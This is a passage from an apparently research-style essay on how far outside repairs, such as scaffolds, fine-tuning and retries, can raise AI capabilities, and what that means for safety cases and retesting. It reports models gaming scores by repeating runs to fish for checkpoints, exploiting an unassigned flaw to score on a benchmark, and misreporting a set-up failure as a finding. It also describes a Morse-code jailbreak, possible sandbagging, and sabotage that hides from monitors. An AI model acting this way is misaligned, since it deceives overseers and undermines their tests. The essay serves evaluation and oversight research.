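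The trial's main limitation for a safety argument is its age. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and every model in the trial is now more than a year old. The participants were also ordinary users with four hours of training in how to use models, and nobody built them a scaffold or connected the models to laboratory software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case or as an estimate of what models could do with such additions. The trial showed that mid-2025 models did not make the work easy for novices, but it did not test whether repaired models would.

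The AI Security Institute has more worrying findings from its own studies. It reports that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for either finding.

The link between use and success is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the novices chose how much to use the model. If 60% of persistent novices succeeded and 20% of the others did, and only the persistent ones used the model heavily, heavy users would be three times as likely to succeed even if the model had no effect. Progress could also lead to more use, since someone who gets further through an experiment has more to ask about. Random assignment largely removes these problems, because persistent people are about equally likely to end up in either group.

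Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the people who had models. The odds of growing cells successfully were 1.39 times as high for a standard increase in use, but the interval of 0.71 to 2.73 was too wide to be conclusive. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A model might help people who know how to use it while making little difference to the average novice, who should not be the main concern in a safety argument.

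### Judgement in research

Research judgement, or taste, is the ability to choose a problem worth solving, design experiments and know what to conclude from them. It is probably the weakest skill of models that do AI research, and it is hard to check quickly because it may take months to see that a project has gone badly.

Epoch tests models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up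 first.

Kelly Hong (2026) reports the next round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes repeated attempts less useful, since a model that judges quality poorly may keep the wrong one.

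In a larger test by Epoch, more computing power didn't make up for poor judgement. Owen and Bye describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement, after correcting for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The task covered only one invention, but newer models that had probably memorised the paper also fell short of its result, so the idea was difficult to carry out as well as to think of.

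Adding more agents has had limited success too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. Even with up to 17 times as many agents, performance levelled off well below the human level. The agents were better at finding the directions people were working in than at turning them into the specific approaches people chose. The comparison measures resemblance to human research, so a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

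*TASTE*, which Baig, Joren and Benton published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2026, directly tests judgement about safety research. A model sees two proposals and chooses the one it thinks experts preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang tested newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*; two scored near chance and one scored below it.

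With only 92 pairs, someone choosing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from chance, and the differences between models may mean very little. People agreed with the experts only 77% of the time, so some of the disagreements are probably about matters on which reasonable researchers differ. Still, the results give no sign that newer models are catching up.

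### Why models do better at choosing experiments

The most striking evidence against cheap repair comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models and people eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or person designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100 chip.

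They recruited 24 experts with recent experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. Their main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach it

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15–4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

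Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this success depended on the separate coding agent, which spared the model the work of programming. When Opus 4.8 did everything itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when a second copy did the coding. The interval around that comparison is wide, but it gives no reason to think that the separate agent explains the success.

The kind of problem probably explains more. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the models, and a model could get a reliable score for each solution, usually in under ten minutes. It could try an idea, see whether the score rose and try another. In TASTE a model has to judge proposals before anyone has run an experiment, and in Epoch's work it has to decide what matters without a score.

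Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score on four of the problems. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell by a similar proportion. With four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. But we'd expect the multiplier to fall by roughly half if quick feedback had been partly substituting for good judgement.

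The models mostly improved on known methods. Fable 5.0 examined 540 of their final submissions and classified none as containing an invented component. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this test can't show that people are more inventive. The experts and models differed more clearly in how they treated results. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

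*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar division in a project where agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they could run the code but produced few new ideas.

A person can therefore repair part of a model's judgement by choosing the problem and supplying a good score, much as a debugger let Big Sleep test vague theories about a bug. This may be easy for a misuser with a clear goal, but it is much harder in research where nobody knows how to measure success, including much alignment research. So poor judgement may limit a model's usefulness for that work more than it limits the harm the model can do.

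A simpler repair is to make the model think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn built a scaffold that kept Opus 5.0 working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. The model began to predict results and list conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement or a decline.

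### Remembering and learning over weeks

A new employee gets better at a job over several weeks, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it has to rely on its scaffold's memory. Continual learning would let a model keep improving from experience without losing what it had already learned.

Written notes can help an agent a great deal. In TasteVal, attempts could last up to five days, and the models kept records of their experiments. GPT-5 was still improving its solution after 30 of the 40 hours of computing in only 21% of its attempts, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. So newer models are better at using what they learn during a long task, even though their weights don't change.

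A longer memory isn't always an advantage. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that research agents tend to get stuck on variations of one idea, and that more compute often doesn't help. His method copies the agent's files to several new agents, each starting with an empty conversation. After a fixed period, the work continues from the agent with the best score. On 13 research and engineering tasks, some lasting several days, this method scored 66% higher than a single continuous run with the same compute, and 44% higher than the best of several independent runs.

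The files evidently contained enough information for a fresh copy of the model to take over. A model that can't remember earlier conversations may therefore still complete a job lasting days, as long as the important facts fit in its notes. Hacking often meets this condition because passwords, network maps and lists of failed attempts are easy to write down.

Notes work less well for skills that come from practice. A person who has spent a month with a difficult machine may recognise a fault without being able to explain how, but an agent can record only what it can put into words. The agent also has to find the right note when it needs it, which gets harder as the notes accumulate. If an early conclusion was wrong, every later copy of the agent may rely on it.

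Two other repairs can store experience outside the conversation. A system can rewrite its own scaffold after each batch of failures, as *Self-Harness* does, which preserves better procedures but does not change the model's underlying skills. A developer can also fine-tune the model regularly on its recent work. This could improve those skills, but the developer needs a way to tell good work from bad, and training on new material can damage older abilities (catastrophic forgetting).

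The evidence from 2026 is much stronger for tasks lasting days than for jobs lasting months. Even the twelve-week project that Maier describes provides little evidence on whether one agent can master a job over that time, since its 936 agents wrote 936 separate studies. A harmful plan that needs months of learning on the job may therefore still be difficult for a model acting alone. But if the plan can be split into pieces that each take a few days, with good notes passed between them, the model's weakness at long-term learning offers much less protection.

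### Gaps that are open and gaps that are expensive

Failed attempts to close a gap are evidence that no cheap repair exists, and the evidence is stronger when the attempts are more varied. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cheap repair exists and that, if it does, each serious team has a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 teams fail independently, the chance that one exists falls to about 11%. If the teams all tried much the same methods, and so made the equivalent of only three independent attempts, it falls only to about 42%.

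The evidence also goes out of date. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, OpenAI's o1 was only 7% as efficient as an expert at choosing experiments, and an evaluator at the time could reasonably have called this a stubborn weakness. Opus 5.5 has since overtaken the experts. Most of that progress came from new models, so it doesn't show that anyone could have repaired o1 cheaply. But a safety argument that assumed models in general were bad at choosing experiments would have failed, and one based on o1's weakness would now have to account for an attacker who uses a newer model for that step.

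To argue that a gap would be slow or expensive to close, a developer needs a reason why this is true of every route, as well as a record of failed attempts. Some physical processes provide such a reason. Cells take days to grow however much a model knows, and no scaffold or fine-tune will speed them up. Everyone has to wait for the cells, but someone who already knows the technique can skip the weeks a novice would spend learning it.

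## Testing for repairs before and after release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge which of its gaps other people could close. Testers try to find out by making repairs themselves. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they measure and the best score somebody else could get from the same model:

elicitation gap = max P(S) − P(S₀)

S₀ is the testers' set-up, and P(S) is the chance of success with a set of repairs S. The maximum covers every set of repairs the other person can afford and knows how to make.

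The gap therefore depends on who that person is and the date. A student with $100 and a government face different gaps for the same model, and both gaps can grow when somebody publishes a better method. Naptime, for example, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one group of tests from 0.20 to 1.00, so the original test had a gap of at least 0.80. The gap can also be negative, if the testers have skills or tools that the other person lacks. A safety argument that relies on the model having failed a test holds only if the gap is zero or less for everyone who might misuse the model.

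### What a failed test leaves open

A test score is a lower bound on capability because a model would do at least as well in the best possible set-up as in the one the testers used. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a model that fails in one set-up may succeed in another. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, calls a capability claim that leaves out the set-up "just a claim about a testing configuration".

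Repeating a test with a poor scaffold is a poor guide to how well the model would do with a good one. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate in that set-up could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the limit falls to 3%, but only for that set-up.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testers have no principled way to tell when they have seen a model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails one part of a dangerous task might also learn that part from information in its prompt. They conclude that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that a model lacks a skill.

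This is convincing for a quick test with a basic scaffold, but less so for weeks of skilled work that included fine-tuning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly counters that the limitations of tests create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden skill.

Even the lower bound can be wrong if the model scored points without doing the task it was given. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench may be inflated. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was assigned and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

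### When a red team can stand in for everyone else

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer, the first author of *Safety Cases*, looks at when a model's failure on a test does show that risk is limited. The method is to replace each person or model that the developer cannot trust with a substitute that is at least as dangerous. A red team stands in for users who might scaffold or fine-tune the model, and a version of the model trained to do its best on dangerous tasks stands in for one that might be holding back.

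Clymer compares the red team with the lone terrorists who might use the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers them, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. If the contractors can't make the model dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

The comparison also has to include time. A hundred contractors working for a month put in about 16,000 hours. Ten people working for a year put in about 20,000, so a small group could overtake a large red team by working longer. Outsiders can also build on one another's published work. Clymer answers that the red team can read the same publications and stay ahead of lone terrorists, but this assumes that the team keeps working after release.

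Barnett and Thiergart accept that this kind of test could work in principle for misuse, though they think it extremely likely that current tests miss important capabilities. Testers may have a real advantage over attackers if only the testers can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. They could probably get more out of the model than amateurs could, but might not match a government. However, a government may have little reason to put much effort into a model that can't do more than its own staff, unless the model makes an attack much cheaper or lets the government operate on a much larger scale.

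Misuse tests need to cover only what people can get out of a model. Clymer's second substitute matters when the worry is a model acting on its own, because the model might use an ability that no tester managed to bring out.

That substitute is often a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow even harmful instructions. This training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, because the reluctance would show up throughout the training. A model that held back only on a few important tests might keep doing so. For example, a developer might randomly divide ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on secret cooperation with other models, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't directly correct this.

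Clymer worries more about ordinary failures. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations is based on the assumption that a model does best when it works the way people do. But on one research benchmark, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so teaching an agent to imitate people could make it worse. The experiments with password-locked models avoided this problem because the researchers already knew which answers were good.

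### Five repairs for $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 GPU-hours on H100 chips, which cost less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a public model with 32 billion weights, and puzzles from a security competition for high-school students. They removed ten puzzles that the agent had no way to solve, then kept 54 for practice and 36 for the final test.

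They tried five changes. The attacker could make more attempts, or allow more rounds of commands and replies within each attempt. The model could read the record of a failed attempt and write advice for its next prompt, train on its own successful runs, or rewrite its scaffold's workflow.

With this budget, the best change improved the score by more than 40%. That is a relative gain, from a success rate of 0.58 to more than 0.81. The researchers' counts of failed tasks show where it came from:

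| Set-up | Attempts per task | Average failures, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, up to 20 rounds | 1 | 16.2 |
| Up to 30 rounds | 1 | 15.1 |
| Trained on its own successes (5 passes) | 1 | 16.8 |
| Rewritten workflow (second version) | 1 | 13.2 |
| Original agent, repeated | 10 | 7.0 |
| New advice in the prompt after each failure | 10 | 6.7 |

(A separate calculation puts the original agent's failures at 15.1, which matches the success rate of 0.58.)

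Wei and colleagues judge that rewriting the prompt has the highest risk potential, but in these counts it never beat plain repetition by a full task, whether the agent had two attempts or ten. Each attempt also uses more of the budget, which covers up to 33 plain attempts but only 15 with new advice. Almost all of the headline gain therefore comes from letting the agent try again.

### When only one attempt counts

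The headline comparison is between one attempt before the changes and several attempts after them. This is reasonable if the attacker can start again from the same point, as when studying a copy of a program on their own computer, but misleading if the target changes after a failure, for example by locking an account. Wei and colleagues call the first kind of setting non-stateful and the second stateful, and recommend assessing them separately.

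The gain is much smaller when each side gets one attempt. The rewritten workflow raised the success rate from 55% to 63%, a relative gain of about 15%, and took less than the full 8 GPU-hours. The ninth version, which would have gone well over the budget, did no better than the second. Allowing 30 rounds instead of 20 raised the rate to 58%, and the researchers found no further benefit beyond 40.

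Self-training made little difference. The agent worked through the practice puzzles once, solving 33, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those runs. The whole process took 7.1 GPU-hours. They report that five passes through this data improved results on the test puzzles, but their failure count rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8. The difference is less than one puzzle, so neither result is strong evidence. After ten passes, the model's attempts were less varied, which makes retrying less useful, and the agent got stuck repeating itself about twice as often.

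A gain of 15% can still matter in a longer plan. If a plan had five steps as hard as these puzzles, and the new workflow helped equally with each, the chance of completing all five in one attempt would rise from 5% to 10%. But the measured gain is only three puzzles out of 36, so it could easily be larger or smaller on another set.

The underlying model also limited how much these changes could help. In a single attempt on two harder sets, the original agent failed an average of 193.5 of 200 tasks and 37.4 of 40. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds reduced failures by fewer than two tasks in each set.

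Wei and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, and they note that real attackers could add web browsing, reinforcement learning or a person who reads the failed runs. They recommend that testers keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, then publish evidence that it has. This would account for the easiest repairs, but a better scaffold could still raise the score.

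### What recent system cards report

Developers describe their tests in system cards, which they publish with a new model. Wei and colleagues compared their method with the hacking tests in several earlier reports. In 2025, OpenAI allowed its o3 and o4-mini models 12 attempts, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. Neither company had its models improve their own prompts, weights or workflow between attempts.

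In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it used scaffolding and prompting where relevant, and calls the results "a lower bound on potential capabilities". It says more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability. OpenAI therefore accepts the main argument against treating a failed test as proof that a model can't do something.

The card also shows how much a test's result can depend on its conditions. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The model had web access, could use up to 64 subagents, and received no ideas from the experts. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked against a version of the browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt it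 to the official release.

Irregular, an outside testing company, tested Astra without access to the public internet and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all their defences in place. Irregular and the other group may have defined "hardened" differently, but a reader who saw only Irregular's result could reasonably have underestimated what Astra can do.

Refusals can hide a skill too. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When the company counted every refusal and incomplete safe answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. This corrects for unwillingness to answer, but not for a poor scaffold or missing tools. OpenAI also used a helpful-only version on some harder biology tests. It did slightly better than the ordinary version on two and slightly worse on another (0.35 against 0.40), so removing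 refusals doesn't always produce the best score.

Anthropic's red teams for Mythos 5.1 mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, with web search and research tools. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Experts also differed widely in how useful they found the same model. Two of the chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it zero. These are ratings rather than measured results, but they suggest a small panel could miss what the most skilled user would get from the model.

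One of Anthropic's exercises tried to reduce this problem by pairing five biologists with experts at using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The teams with plant-disease specialists did slightly better overall, but the best team of general biologists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. With only five teams, the exercise is weak evidence about the effect of specialist knowledge, but such teams resemble a capable group of misusers more closely than a biologist working alone with an unfamiliar tool does.

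Neither company describes fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task as part of these tests. OpenAI mentions only that it could raise the results, and Anthropic does not list it among its methods for assessing biological and chemical risks. A former OpenAI employee had already criticised this omission in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a particular dangerous task, and according to the essay, there was little public evidence that it was doing so. OpenAI did run such a test in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss.

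A developer that keeps its weights private has a reasonable excuse for testing without fine-tuning, since outsiders can't freely fine-tune the model. That excuse doesn't hold if somebody steals the weights or if the model hides a skill when prompted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which includes fine-tuning on the tested capability, with effort matched to the resources of likely attackers. The framework scored 75% on this point, partly because it did not specify those resources.

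### Gains that come from outside the model

Better testing may not be enough if most improvement happens outside the model. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI described "non-model gains", which are improvements that do not come from a model's main training or the standard training that follows it.

Inference gains come from using more computing power when the model runs, for example to reason for longer or compare many answers. Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from resources that the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data. Many of the biggest improvements combine these. For example, a hacking agent can use a good scaffold to look for flaws and extra computing power to test thousands of possibilities.

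Goemans and colleagues argue that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient" if developers rely on it alone. The developer has to guess what a large number of people will later try, and better models make more elaborate systems worth building. Twenty optional additions to a model could be combined in more than a million ways. Most would be pointless, but the testers have to work out which ones are not. Once somebody finds a good scaffold, other people can copy it for almost nothing.

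They suggest that developers ask what a particular kind of user could achieve with given resources in a given time, instead of looking for a model's absolute limit. This fits the definition of the elicitation gap at the start of this section and makes test results easier to interpret. For example, a developer could report that three skilled people with $10,000 and two months had failed.

The main objection is again that the underlying model limits what any of these additions can achieve. Some gains from a new model are hard to match with a scaffold. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled to play *Pokémon FireRed* even with scaffolds that gave them extra tools, but Fable 5 finished it with a minimal scaffold that only let it see the screen. In OpenAI's tests of breaking out of restricted software environments, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one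 of 22 targets and Astra on ten.

Goemans and colleagues accept that model-level tests are still necessary. They argued earlier that better public models let more people do dangerous things, and they add that extra computation can narrow the gap between models. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with public weights, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

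The objection is strongest for weak models, such as the one that failed nearly all of the harder hacking tasks. It offers little reassurance about a strong model with only one weak capability, where developers would most like to use the weakest-link argument.

### Gains recorded after release

Researchers have documented many improvements to models that were already available. The table gives examples from 2025 and 2026, including some from earlier sections:

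| Date | Model | Change | Gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2024 AIME | About 7 chip-hours |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Repeated attempts with new advice | 58% to over 81% on hacking puzzles | Under $36 |
| 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Repeatedly combining its own answers | Level with larger models such as o3-mini (high) | Not reported |
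| Autumn 2025 | Claude, in Claude Code | A complex scaffold by a Chinese state-sponsored group | No test score | Not reported |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.0 | A scaffold that made it think for longer | 1.38 times as efficient at choosing experiments (interval 0.86–2.18, so possibly no gain) | 53% more per attempt |

Goemans and colleagues cite the third and fourth cases but give no costs for either. The state-sponsored group's scaffold is the only case here in which somebody adapted a model for actual harm. It shows that attackers make such repairs, but nobody has published a score with and without the scaffold, so we can't tell how much they gain.

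The list also favours successes, because people rarely publish a scaffold that didn't work. None of these cases compares a developer's original test of a dangerous skill with a repeat a year later that uses the same weights and the best new methods. That comparison would measure the elicitation gap directly. The old model would have to attempt the same tasks in both the original and new set-ups, so that changes to the test were not mistaken for progress.

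Some discoveries after release concern safeguards rather than skills. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after its release. The model already had the information, and the Morse code only got past its refusal. A failed test can likewise hide an ability the model already has. Fixing the Morse code problem requires a better safeguard. A new scaffold raises a different problem because it can add abilities, which makes a previously accurate estimate out of date.

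### Testing again

Clymer concedes that no red team can match the whole machine-learning research community working over several years. Clymer therefore proposes testing for a short period, during which methods change little, and then testing again. If a new scaffold has made the model dangerous, the developer can restrict access, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

Retesting after release works only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If someone steals them or the developer publishes them, a new test can still warn people about the danger, but the developer can't take the model back. Anyone with a copy can then use every later improvement in scaffolds or fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a theft also removes much of the testers' advantage over attackers, because the thief can fine-tune the model too. An argument that relies on retesting therefore depends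 on the weights being secure. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them.

Even when a model's weights are secure, attackers can use a new method before the developer tests for it. If the developer tests every 12 weeks and a method appears at a random time, attackers have it for an average of six weeks before the next test begins. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching benchmark leaderboards, research papers and public code, and testing again when a promising method appears. This would shorten the delay for public methods but not for secret ones. A company that runs the model itself may notice a secret method by monitoring how people use the model, though a skilled attacker could hide it by dividing the work between accounts.

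Forecasts could help developers decide how often to test. The effect of extra computing often follows a regular curve, so a developer can estimate the effect of using ten times as much, but the effects of scaffolds are harder to predict. Barnett and Thiergart add that a new method could improve a dangerous skill and its early warning signs at the same time, so developers would not see the warning signs first.

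Models that keep learning while in use would make testing for repairs harder, since their weights could change between tests without any outsider modifying them. If a developer plans to make a model's weights public, the test before release is the last one that can change that decision, so it has to allow for repair methods that nobody has invented yet.

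## Safety margins that allow for repair, in company policy and law

A developer that can't test every possible repair can leave a safety margin by restricting a model before it reaches a dangerous level of capability. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a "safety buffer", under which policies would restrict a model if later improvements in scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning would probably make it dangerous, even if it was harmless when tested. They also warned that rules covering only organisations with very large computing resources would no longer be enough, because many others can afford these improvements.

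### What a margin has to specify

A claim that a model is "well below the danger level" is hard to check, because it depends on what other people do next. A developer relying on a missing skill should answer five questions:

1. Who could supply the skill?
2. What access do they have to the model?
3. What would the cheapest repair cost them?
4. How many independent gaps would remain afterwards?
5. How soon would the developer notice?

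Access to a model determines which repairs are possible. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model in private. A customer of a fine-tuning service can also change the model, but the company can screen the training data and test the result. A customer who gets only the finished model and a fixed set of tools may still build a scaffold around them, though the company can see the requests and close the account.

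The fourth question is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model lacks two skills, and for each there is a 30% chance that somebody will supply it within a year. The chance that both gaps close is 9% if the repairs are independent, but 30% if one new tool would supply both skills. In that case, the second gap adds no protection.

A margin also has to last until the developer can respond. Suppose a developer tests every six months and each round takes a month to finish. A repair that appears just after one round could go unmeasured for seven months. At the informal rate mentioned earlier, post-training improvements make models three times more efficient each year, which is a factor of about 1.9 over seven months. A margin smaller than that could disappear before the next result. That rate is also an average, and the one skill that matters may improve much faster.

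The answers look very different for the two kinds of model in this table:

| Question | Model with published weights | Model kept inside a company for alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Who could repair it? | Anyone who downloads it | The company's staff, perhaps with the model's help |
| What access do they have? | Complete and permanent | Complete, under the company's rules |
| What would it cost? | The price of the cheapest route anyone finds | Little, compared with the research budget |
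| How many gaps remain? | Fewer as methods improve | Fewer each time the company fixes a weakness |
| How soon would the developer notice? | Possibly never | Soon, if it retests after every change |

### A model with published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer rely on refusals or monitoring. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) judged that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of the original training cost. It added that a model with dangerous skills might be unable to pass safety tests if the company released the weights or offered unmoderated fine-tuning. A safety argument for an open model therefore has to rest almost entirely on the model lacking dangerous capabilities and on nobody adding the missing capabilities later.

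No safety margin is guaranteed to hold indefinitely. If a model needed a 20-fold gain in efficiency to get past its weak step, and efficiency tripled every year, that would take about two years and nine months. People would still have their copies of the model by then.

The developer can reply that better open models will exist by then, so this one will add little risk. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it released gpt-oss. This argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require the gap to last, but it only addresses whether the model makes things worse, not whether it is safe. In 2023, Anthropic refused to reason this way about its own models. To avoid a race to the bottom, it measured risk against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI, including other companies' language models.

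Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows comparisons with competitors. If such a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even when its contribution is small.

### A model kept inside a company

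A safety margin should be easiest to set for a model that never leaves its developer, because the company chooses the scaffold, controls the tools, keeps the logs and can retest whenever it changes something. Outsiders can't repair the model unless they steal it.

A safety margin that relies on a model's weakest capability is hard to maintain because the company itself wants to repair that weakness. A model that loses track of long projects or gives up on complicated experiments is a poor alignment researcher, so its developers will work on those weaknesses first. A model trying to sabotage research or escape would need many of the same skills.

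Suppose sabotage requires the model to complete a long, complex job, which it manages 10% of the time, and to hide its actions from a monitor, which it manages 5% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 0.5%. The company then improves the scaffold until the model completes 60% of long jobs. The model's research becomes much more useful. Nobody has tried to make it better at sabotage, but the chance of successful sabotage rises sixfold to 3%, and the safety argument now depends almost entirely on the monitor.

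A developer should distinguish between weaknesses it wants to fix and weaknesses it can leave alone. For example, a model that is bad at passing a bank's identity checks can still be just as useful for alignment research. Unreliability on complex tasks would seriously limit that research, so the developer will want to fix it, and a safety argument based on it will probably not hold for long.

Anthropic's arguments have relied on both kinds. Its *2025 pilot risk report* began the case that Claude Opus 4 would not commit serious sabotage by citing the model's weak reliability on highly complex tasks and its weak ability to deceive people during them. Anthropic found these weaknesses reassuring but insufficient on their own, and said it lacked high confidence that its tests had brought out the model's full ability to sabotage. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 again cites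 limited reliability on complex tasks, as part of a claim that the model could not undermine the assessment of its alignment.

Anthropic begins the corresponding part of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This is a better foundation, because a company has little commercial reason to train a model to act in secret. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that these capabilities could be stronger than it believes, and its argument also relies on safeguards and on evidence about the models' behaviour. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low in the same report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

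It may also be unusually hard to keep a model ignorant of covert behaviour if it does alignment research. Designing monitors requires understanding how a model could get past them, so a model that is good at alignment research will probably know more about evading oversight than one that is equally good at chemistry.

The company could withhold something the research doesn't need, such as internet access or a shared memory between copies of the model. That may work well, but the model could do harm if it got the tool back, so in the terms of *Safety Cases* this is a control argument rather than an inability argument.

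### Noticing when the margin has gone

Retesting after every change can be difficult even for a company that has all the data. Anthropic, for example, has found it hard to tell how close its models are to automating its own research.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and was more subjective than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use a model every day can notice failures that don't show up in benchmarks, but 16 opinions are weak support for a safety margin, especially when they all come from employees of the company that wants to use the model.

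The threshold in version 3.4 is higher. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If progress is normally equivalent to a ninefold increase in training compute each year, double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

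*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's account of this threshold changed in early November. On 2 November, the company told investors that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 9 November, it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it reported that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true.

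METR had also reviewed the unredacted August report and used the report's figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, just short of a doubling. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

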